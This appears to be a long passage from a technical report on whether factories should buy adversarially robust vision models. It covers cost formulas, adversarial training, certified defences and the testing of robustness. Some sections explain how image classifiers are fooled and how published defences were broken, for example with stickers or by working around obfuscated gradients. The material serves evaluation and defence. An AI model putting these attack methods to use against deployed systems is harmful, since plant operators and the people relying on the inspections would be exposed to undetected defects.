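Suppose a robust version of Magic Eye costs an extra €50,000 and analyses a billion photographs over its lifetime, so D is €0.00005. With one attack per million photographs and no loss of accuracy, the model would withstand 990 of 1,000 attacks, so c is €50,000 divided by 990, or about €50.50. If the model loses half the accuracy that the break-even condition permits, c doubles to about €101.

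These are modest sums for a fault that could stop a car plant, so in this example the construction cost is not the main obstacle. That cost could be much higher in practice, since Raff and colleagues report that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation. Accuracy is the harder constraint, because once z reaches A·p, no value of c makes the robust model worthwhile. Raising the cost of errors also raises the cost of the extra errors that the robust model makes. Only more frequent attacks, or a bigger gap between c_a and c_n, can change the result.

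As printed, the paper's second equation lacks a z, and its third has a minus sign where the cost of attacks on the robust model should be added, but the stated results are correct. Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the standard model is least accurate, which does not fit these results. According to z = A·p, attacks can cause less further loss when the standard model is less accurate, because they do no additional harm on inputs it would have got wrong anyway.

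### Attacks that fail, and errors that differ

The assumption about which attacks succeed is generous to robust models. To relax it, let a be the ordinary model's robust accuracy and b the robust model's, both against the attacks that actually occur. The break-even condition becomes

p·c_a·(b − a) = (1 − p)·c_n·z

Raff and colleagues in effect set a to zero and b to A − z. If instead a third of attacks succeed against the ordinary model and a tenth succeed against the robust one, b − a falls from 0.99 to about 0.23, and the permitted loss in the Magic Eye example falls from about 0.01 points to about 0.002.

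The highest success rate they cite for attackers with imperfect knowledge is a third, based on *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards and Forsythe, 2021). The attackers in those experiments could not query the target, and their substitute model's training data only partly matched the target's. Success varied with the dataset and did not depend on the overlap in the expected way. A plant therefore can't assume it is safe just because nobody else has photographs of its conveyor.

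Using a single c_n for all ordinary errors is another simplification. A false alarm from Magic Eye takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, while a missed crack could lose a shift of production. If a robust model's extra mistakes were nearly all false alarms, z would matter less than the formula suggests. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a training method in which the developer specifies how harmful each kind of misclassification would be, and training concentrates on preventing the harmful ones, such as a worn bolt passing as sound. The method worked in experiments, but only on small models and against simple attacks.

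There is also some disagreement about whether lower accuracy is itself a security weakness. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the model will misjudge an ordinary input. A robust model that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs is easier to beat this way. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, argues in the same paper that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. His view seems to fit the Magic Eye case better, because someone who wants a particular bolt to fail unnoticed gains little from random misses elsewhere on the conveyor but a lot from a sticker that works wherever they put it.

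### Attackers who respond

The formula uses a fixed p, but attackers choose their targets. In *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) found that companies did better when they expected attackers to react to their defences than when they took attackers' effort as given, unless their estimate of that effort was almost correct. The gap shrank over time if companies updated their estimates from the attacks they observed, but a plant that has never detected an attack on its cameras has little evidence for such updates.

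Attackers' responses could shift the result either way. A robust model might deter people who would otherwise have tried, a benefit the formula leaves out. It might also just send them to an easier method. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers take the easiest route to their goal. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign defeats a self-driving car's sign detector more reliably than a subtle sticker does, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. At Škoda, smearing grease on the lens might be enough. If attackers switch to grease, the robust model prevents none of the harm but still makes its extra mistakes.

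Raff and colleagues accept that p will change. They expect attacks on models eventually to become the easiest option as companies improve their conventional security, and recommend that companies at least include robustness in their long-term plans.

Average losses also don't show whether attacks happen separately or all at once. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) uses its title term for a flaw that lets an attacker defeat every system of the same design, as when one forged key card opens every hotel door with a certain lock. Suppose a supplier sells the same inspection model to fifty plants. If each plant independently has a 1% chance of a successful attack each year, the supplier can expect an average of one incident every two years. If one sticker design works everywhere, there may instead be a 1% chance each year that all fifty plants are hit together. The expected number of incidents is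 the same, so the formula gives the same answer, but the supplier might survive only the first case. Magic Eye was built for one conveyor, so it is less exposed, though one sticker design might still hide many bolts.

A company using the formula would normally enter only the costs it bears. If a missed defect injures a customer and the law or a contract makes somebody else pay, the company would enter a small c_a even though the harm is large.

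### Cheaper protection around the model

A company can also reduce p, or the harm from a successful attack, without replacing the model. Raff and colleagues propose several ways to do this.

One alternative to buying a robust model is to restrict who can supply inputs. An online service can require customers to register with a credit card before they submit anything, which makes attacks riskier and easier to trace. A factory can control who gets near the conveyor that its camera inspects. Retraining a model every quarter may also make an attack developed against the old version less effective, although each retrained model needs checking again.

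They also recommend that every company audit a random sample of predictions, whether or not it worries about attacks. People carefully label the sampled inputs and compare their answers with the model's, which gives an upper bound on p. If auditors find no attacks among n randomly chosen photographs, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one photograph in a million is under attack would therefore mean examining three million, which would take more than 4,000 hours at five seconds each. Checking 3,000 photographs would only show that p is below 0.1%. If attacked errors cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones, an attack rate of 0.1% would still justify an accuracy loss of 9 points. A small audit can reveal frequent attacks but can't rule out the rare, expensive ones that matter most here.

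The remaining option is to add checks that do not use machine learning, such as hand-written rules. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines learned and conventional methods in several layers. A spammer has to get past all the layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many attempts.

Government advice for industrial sites relies heavily on similar measures. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It recommends that plants keep a person involved in critical decisions, be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. For a system that recommends maintenance, the guidance suggests read-only access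 to plant data, a statistical check for unusual predictions, a log of all inputs and outputs, and regular attempts to attack the system. It urges more caution where AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and suggests adding safety limits, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person has to intervene.

The same arithmetic applies to these alternatives. Suppose a vibration sensor catches 60% of the worn bolts that stickers hide from Magic Eye. At one attack per million photographs, with the costs assumed earlier, this saves the equivalent of 60 ordinary errors per million. If the sensor also raises more than 60 needless alerts per million photographs, it is not worth buying only as a defence against attackers. But the sensor is also useful without attacks, unlike a robust model that is less accurate on ordinary photographs.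 It catches bolts that Magic Eye misses because of dust, glare or a poor angle, so the plant might buy it even if p were zero.

### Companies that should buy robust models

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments and their suppliers, banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They advise these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then make the riskiest models more robust and reduce the remaining risk through changes outside the models. Robustness may cost less when developers design the defence for the specific problem instead of using a general-purpose method.

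In a review of reported attacks, robust models looked most useful where attackers had a copy of the model to study, either because they had stolen it or because the company had shipped it to users. Antivirus software is the clearest case, since anyone can install it and experiment on it.

A robust model could therefore be worth buying for one plant but not for another that uses the same kind of camera. An outsider can't buy a copy of Magic Eye to practise on. A supplier that installs one model in thousands of inspection cameras is more like the antivirus company, even if no single customer would find it worthwhile to commission a robust model. The supplier could also spread the development cost over all its customers, although each would still lose accuracy.

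### How to estimate the quantities

Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to assign rough values, such as "low" and "large", to p, z, D and c_a for different kinds of attack. A company would need evidence from its own plant, some of which is much easier to get than the rest.

| Quantity | Evidence that could estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | A careful human check of a random sample of predictions | Serious defects are rare, so the sample must be large |
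| z | A test of both models on the same plant data | The result depends on the perturbation budget |
| D | Developers' hours and computing bills, including retraining | Suppliers may not disclose them |
| c_n | Records of scrap, needless repairs and stoppages | Misses and false alarms need separate figures |
| c_a | Staged attacks followed through to their consequences, and contracts that say who pays | Few real cases exist for comparison |
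| p | Incident records, audits and monitoring | Successful attacks may go unnoticed |

Academic papers provide little information about the costs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none measured the human effort involved.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because an experiment can show that an attack works but not how often anyone will try it. A company can partly avoid the problem by calculating how common attacks would have to be for a robust model to break even. Suppose a robust version of Magic Eye would lose 3.5 points of accuracy, the smallest of Bunzel's averages, and attacked errors cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones. The robust model would then break even only if about one photograph in 2,700 were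 under attack, or some 165 in every circuit. Škoda's engineers could rule out a rate that high without knowing the true one. But if an attacked error could kill someone and cost a million times as much as an ordinary one, the model would break even at one attacked photograph every sixty circuits, a rate they could not easily rule out.

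## Laboratory experiments on what robustness costs in accuracy and computing

Researchers have spent years measuring two of the quantities in the cost model: the accuracy a robust model loses and the extra computing it needs. They have worked mostly with small photographs of things like frogs and trucks, and mostly on adversarial training.

### A search inside every training step

Ordinary training repeats a short cycle. The computer runs a batch of images through the network and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the answers are wrong. It then works backwards to find how each of the network's weights affected the loss, and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. Adversarial training adds a search for the most damaging change to each image before the weights move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote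 the whole procedure as one problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and L for the loss, and the other symbols are the same as before. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so the computer approximates it:

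1. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken K steps, then update the weights using the altered image and its correct label.

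For colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, in seven steps of 2 levels each. Without the random start, a pixel with a value of 120 could reach 128 in four steps. The other three steps matter for pixels whose most damaging direction of change switches as neighbouring pixels change.

Each search step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training with K search steps per update therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Seven steps should take eight times as long, but in their timings seven-step training took 6.9 times as long, at 5,418 minutes compared with 780. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient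 Magnitude* (2021) reports 20 million backward passes for a one-step method and 80 million for a seven-step one, the expected ratio of two to eight.

### Eight times the computing, or a thousand?

Raff and colleagues claim that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computing, citing Mądry and colleagues. For Mądry and colleagues' experiments, however, the K + 1 rule gives only 8 times the usual computing for the colour photographs and 41 times for handwritten digits, where the search took 40 steps.

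A larger network could make up the lost accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that robust models need more capacity, and made the layers of their photograph classifier ten times as wide. The computing a layer needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so the wider layers need about 100 times as much. With adversarial training added, the total might be 800 times what it takes to train the narrow network normally. But the extra width also improves a normally trained network, so attributing all the extra computing to robustness is misleading.

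The extra training data supports the claim better. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best model on 500 million images, nearly all of them synthetic. They calculated that an update with their ten-step method needs about nine times the computing of an ordinary update. The factor is slightly below eleven (ten search steps plus the update itself) because the search steps can skip the calculations for the weights. An ordinary run that makes 200 passes over the 50,000 real training images processes 10 million images. The robust run processes 50 times as many, with nine times the computing for each, so it needs 450 times the computing for the same network. If the ordinary run makes only 100 passes, the figure is 900.

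The claim is therefore about right for a record-setting model but far too high for plain adversarial training. A plant's network that normally trains in ten hours would take about 80 hours with seven-step adversarial training, which is inconvenient but hardly a reason to abandon the method.

### Cheaper versions and how they fail

Shafahi and colleagues removed most of the extra computation by using each backward pass twice, once to update the weights and once to update the attack. Their method trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up, and goes through the full dataset correspondingly fewer times. Training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training.

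In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to a one-step search that researchers had dismissed as useless, and started it from a random point. An epoch (one pass over the data) then takes as much computation as two ordinary ones. By also using other standard ways to speed up training, they trained a classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. The budget is 8/255 throughout.

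| Training method | Computing (ordinary = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, eight repeats | 1 | 86.0% | 46.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, one step | 2 per epoch | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues, seven steps | 7 to 8 | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, ten steps and 500 million images | 450 to 900 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

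Bartoldson and colleagues used a harder set of attacks than the other studies in these rows, so their lead is probably larger than it looks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a fast-trained model from 2020 scores 43.21% on that harder test.

One-step training can also fail in a way that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. When Wong and colleagues increased the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy rose to 86%, but robust accuracy against a multi-step attack fell to zero. The network had learned to resist only the one-step attack used in training, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting.

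*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%. Four runs are limited evidence, since a method that collapses half the time would get through four in a row once in sixteen attempts. Only a multi-step method did better in the paper's comparison, and it required several times as much computation.

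### The best scores so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A fixed set of attacks can overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. The next table gives the most robust model on each of three RobustBench lists, as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026, and the highest accuracy of any ordinary model. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones.

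| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best ordinary model, and an attacker can still fool it on about a quarter of all images. If all errors were equally harmful and every attack on the ordinary model succeeded, then by the break-even formula the robust model would be the better choice only when more than about 7% of images were attacked.

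On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.54% to 91.0%. The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 14, though the comparison is a little unfair because the best ordinary models often use different designs.

All three records date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues had set the previous CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% that year. They had first done more than 230 training runs to work out how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of data. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of how much computing was used. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The next record, 75.28%, came from adjusting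 a network of the same design after training.

The predicted ceiling partly reflects a flaw in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some convincingly showed something else. The panel was small, but its result suggests that a budget of 8/255 sometimes breaks the rule that a person should judge the altered image much as before. Excluding those 727 images raises the model's score to 79.49%.

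Later papers have mostly worked on add-on defences and on training that needs less computing, and their baseline models score well below the record results. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the plain adversarially trained network scores 87.57% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.18% in the hardest test. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% and 45.8% in 2017. A developer who uses the basic method today, without the extra data and larger networks, gets roughly the same results as in 2017.

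### Why robust models lose accuracy

One explanation, which Raff and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, is that ordinary models rely on cues that are useful but fragile. In an invented example, the dark outline of a crack is enough to classify 90% of beams correctly, and faint variations in the paint, each about 5 brightness levels, raise this to 99%. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can reverse all the paint cues but cannot hide the outline. A model trained against this attacker learns to ignore the paint, so it is right only 90% of the time even when nobody attacks.

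Several results fit this account. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% clean accuracy with adversarial training and 95.2% with ordinary training on the same photographs. Accuracy also falls less when the attacker is allowed smaller changes, as expected if a weaker attacker can reverse fewer cues. RobustBench's second CIFAR-10 list limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to 0.5, a change of only about 2.3 brightness levels if spread evenly over the image. The top model on that list has 95.51% clean accuracy, about the same as an ordinary network of a related design.

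Robust models also seem to rely more on what people can see. When Shafahi and colleagues made large changes to images to fool their robust networks, the altered images often looked to a person like the wrong class. In the check by Bartoldson and colleagues, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network on 39% of the invalid images.

The other explanation is that robust models lack training data and capacity. A robust network has to classify each example and all the images close to it correctly, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. Wider networks did better. Using hundreds of millions of synthetic images and a larger network, Bartoldson and colleagues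 improved on the 2017 results by about 6 points on clean images and 28 points on attacked images, with the same limit on how much the attack could change each image.

Fragile cues alone do not easily explain why the accuracy loss shrank between 2017 and 2024, because an attacker could reverse the same cues in both years. Much of the early loss therefore came from too little data and too small a network. Fragile cues and these limits probably both contribute to the remaining gap, but these experiments cannot separate their effects, since nobody has trained a robust model with unlimited data.

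In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied why high robustness is so difficult by examining the set of all possible images that a network confidently puts in one class, such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and for an ordinary network this set extends in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. The set fills so much of the space that almost any image is close to one the network labels "cat", even if that nearby image looks like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but even the best network's set extended in far more directions than real photographs do. This is a correlation, and the causal argument is exact only for a simplified geometric model. Still, the result suggests that the leaderboard's gains have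 not come from networks that see as people do.

### Dimmer lamps and a nervous robot

A plant might accept some loss of accuracy if adversarial training also helped its cameras cope with dust and poor light. Raff and colleagues write that robust models are not commonly more accurate on natural data, but give no measurements. There is little reason to expect general protection, because adversarial training prepares a network for the worst change within a small budget, and natural changes that look harmless are often much larger. If a lamp fades by 10%, a bright pixel drops by about 25 levels, three times the CIFAR-10 budget.

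RobustBench tests robustness to common corruptions on a separate set of images. Gupta and Passerone describe a version of ImageNet with 75 such corruptions, including noise, blur and weather. A plant should run a similar test on its own photographs before assuming that a robust model will help or harm.

Mathias Lechner and colleagues tried adversarial training on a real robot in 2021, as described in TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*. One neural network recognised hand gestures from camera images, and another steered the robot using readings from a lidar, a laser distance sensor. The researchers trained the camera network at three levels of adversarial strength, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell considerably as the level rose. The adversarially trained network sometimes switched the robot on or off when nobody had given a command.

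The researchers trained the lidar network to be especially cautious around obstacles, though not with adversarial training. It would not drive the robot into narrow hallways that the ordinary version handled easily. The ordinary version never crashed the robot in their trials.

Lechner's main point is that an error rate doesn't show when the errors happen. If two networks are each wrong 5% of the time, but one makes isolated mistakes and the other makes them in a row, only the second is likely to drive the robot into a wall. Audi's grinding arm can tolerate fewer such errors than Magic Eye, which sends its alerts to a person. The study covers one robot with the training methods of its time, and newer methods might lose less accuracy. Its results are still a good reason to test a robust model in the machine it will control rather than rely on its average score.

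### What a certificate proves

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may still be found. A certified defence guarantees that a model's prediction will stay the same under perturbations up to a set size, but that prediction can still be wrong, such as when the model classifies a cracked beam as sound.

Early methods of this kind worked mainly on small networks, small images and small budgets. Shafahi and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with the first certified defence for ImageNet, in 2019. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change with a straight-line size below R can alter the result, where

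R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by less than one brightness level. Stronger noise would increase R if p stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, so fewer of the noisy copies get the same label.

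Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. A sticker is far outside this limit, since changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from black to white, under 1% of the picture, is a change of about 35 on the same scale.

Smoothing is also slow. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the network must give the same answer for 688 noisy copies of a photograph. The 450,000 photographs in one circuit of Magic Eye would require about 310 million network runs. Škoda could certify a few important photographs this way, but hardly all of them.

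Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that certified guarantees were weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieved against actual attacks. In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues still saw significant obstacles to using certificates in practice. Practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification methods, and the word "guaranteed" may lead them to expect more security than they get.

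### From benchmark photographs to a plant

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain objects photographed from many angles in many settings, whereas a fixed inspection camera takes nearly the same picture thousands of times a day. This might reduce the accuracy loss, because the task is easier, or increase it, because defects may be very faint. The standard budget, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels, may not make sense for inspection images. If a crack is 16 levels darker than the metal around it, an attacker can erase it by brightening the crack by 8 levels and darkening the metal by 8. A person would then miss the crack too, so the image would not be an adversarial example.

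The most effective training methods also need data that plants rarely have. Bartoldson and colleagues found that better synthetic images made models more robust, but the generators that produced the synthetic CIFAR-10 images were trained on thousands of real examples per class. A plant may have only 40 photographs of cracked beams. Škoda's engineers modelled rare defects in a virtual environment, which could help, but CIFAR-10 scores can't be used to estimate how much.

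Accuracy scores can mislead when defects are rare. If one beam in a thousand has a crack, a model that calls every beam sound has 99.9% clean accuracy and 99.9% robust accuracy, because no attack can change its answer. The very small networks in the 2017 experiments had also come to behave this way, but the problem is obvious on a balanced set of ten classes. A plant would have to report robust accuracy separately for each defect, and with few examples the figures would be imprecise. If a model withstands attacks on 30 of 40 cracked beams, the true rate could be from about 60% to 86%.

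Model size is another obstacle. The record CIFAR-10 network has more than 300 million weights, for images 32 pixels square, whereas Magic Eye runs ten networks at once on a computer that travels with the conveyor. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a smaller model of 79 million weights, and estimated that halving a network's size requires only about 10% more computing in training. Below some size, models lose robustness too, and only a trial on the plant's own hardware could establish where that happens for a particular inspection task.

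A plant that has only a sealed model file from its supplier cannot run the trial, because adversarial training requires the weights and the training images. RobustBench offers more than 80 robust models for download, but they recognise benchmark classes and would need retraining on the plant's parts. The plant could still apply smoothing to the sealed model, since smoothing needs only the model's outputs. But the model would probably misclassify many of the noisy image copies that smoothing uses, unless the supplier had trained it on noisy images.

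## What it costs to test a vision system against an attacker

To test accuracy, the tester compares the model's answers on new photographs with the correct ones, and the estimate gets more precise as the sample grows. In an attack test, the tester finds a weakness if a sticker makes the model pass a worn bolt. But if the sticker fails, a better one might still work, so the test has no natural end. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, treats robustness as a separate measure from ordinary performance, because models that outperform people on normal images can drop to the level of random guessing under attack.

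A credible test therefore needs an adaptive attack. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker designs such an attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, the tester needs a new attack that accounts for the change.

The same paper recommends combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 photographs, and a second fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. A real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given photograph, so the correct figure is 40%.

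Repeating this work is expensive. If an adaptive test of one network takes a specialist two weeks and a plant retrains its networks every quarter, testing Magic Eye's ten networks would take 80 weeks of specialist work a year. Rerunning last quarter's attacks would be much cheaper, but if those attacks failed, the plant would not know whether the new model was robust or the attacks were out of date.

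### How published defences failed

Many published defences looked strong until someone tested them properly. As *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could evade ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, researchers examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and at least partly defeated all seven that relied on obfuscated gradients.

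Obfuscated gradients can make a fragile model look robust. Most attacks calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's score, then use the results to alter the image. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated effect is zero and gives no indication of how to alter the pixel, even though the network is as fragile as before.

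*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way around this. The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's answer, but when working backwards to find a direction in which to change the image, treats the rounding step as though it left its input unchanged. The resulting direction is approximate but often good enough.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences added no robustness. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the original ones and used only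 well-known tools, so the original testers needed a careful analysis of each defence more than better software. A plant has reason to be cautious about a supplier's robustness figures, since even specialists writing for expert reviewers got theirs wrong.

Adversarial training has remained effective against adaptive attacks, but it does not protect against threat models other than the one used in training. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 combinations. Worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below that of random guessing.

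### What AutoAttack automates

AutoAttack, the suite behind the RobustBench scores, was meant to make the basic test depend less on the tester's skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks that need no tuning. Two are improved versions of the multi-step search used in adversarial training. They start with large steps and check at set points whether the search is still making progress. If it has stalled, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so obfuscated gradients do not affect it.

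One of the improved searches also corrects a numerical problem. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change its answers. But larger scores can push the usual loss so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack stops working. Croce and Hein found a published model in which the gradient was rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Their alternative loss uses a ratio of differences between scores, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number.

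Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Its four attacks are fixed, so it cannot adapt to an unusual defence.

Running AutoAttack takes a manageable amount of computing. With Croce and Hein's settings, an image that withstands all four attacks requires about 6,900 runs of the network, so a sample of 1,000 photographs requires at most about 7 million. Applying the suite to factory models is harder. The alternative loss, in the form AutoAttack uses, requires scores for at least four classes, so it cannot run on an inspection model that only sorts parts into sound and defective, or on a network that predicts remaining useful life, which has no classes.

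### Thirty million photographs without an error

Showing that a model is safe in ordinary operation can require much larger samples. If its error rate is p, the chance that it classifies n independent photographs correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives about 3/p, the rule of three that also applies to audits of predictions. A tester therefore needs about 30 million photographs without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in ten million. At ten images a second, this takes about 35 days. If the model makes one error, the tester needs about 47 million photographs and 55 days.

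Establishing the correct answer for every photograph is harder than running the model. At five seconds each, 30 million photographs would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. The photographs also need to be independent. Magic Eye takes 30 million in about 67 circuits of the same conveyor, so a bolt that causes an error once will probably cause it again.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose the bolt classifier had 400 readings instead of four, each with a weight of 2 or −2, and an input scored 20 above the threshold. If every reading can change by 0.05, an attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by 40 and will always succeed on the first attempt. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 2. They would lower it by 20 less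 than once in 10²³ attempts, so a tester who tried 30 million of them would almost certainly find no errors.

### Safety integrity levels

Targets as strict as one in ten million come from functional safety. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level limits how often a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a hand comes near, may fail dangerously. The limit is a probability of failure each time the function is needed if that is at most once a year, and a number of dangerous failures per hour if the function is needed more often or continuously.

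In a 2023 survey of attacks and defences, Charles Meyers, Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth used these levels to judge image classifiers. Meyers's 2025 doctoral thesis at Umeå University, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reprints the survey. The survey's limits differ from those in the standard.

| Level | IEC 61508, rare demands (per demand) | IEC 61508, frequent or continuous (per hour) | Survey, "on-demand" (per second) | Survey, "continuous" (per second) |
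|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² |

The survey's continuous limits are roughly the standard's hourly limits converted to seconds and rounded down, which makes them slightly too strict. Its on-demand limits are wrong because they repeat the standard's hourly limits for continuous operation but label them as failures per second. The survey also describes SIL 1 and SIL 2 as generally unacceptable, although both are valid targets for functions whose failure would do less harm. In the thesis, Meyers gives the same ranges as failures per year and calls them risk classes, with class I as unacceptable. Calling them risk classes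 confuses the size of a danger with the reliability of the protection against it.

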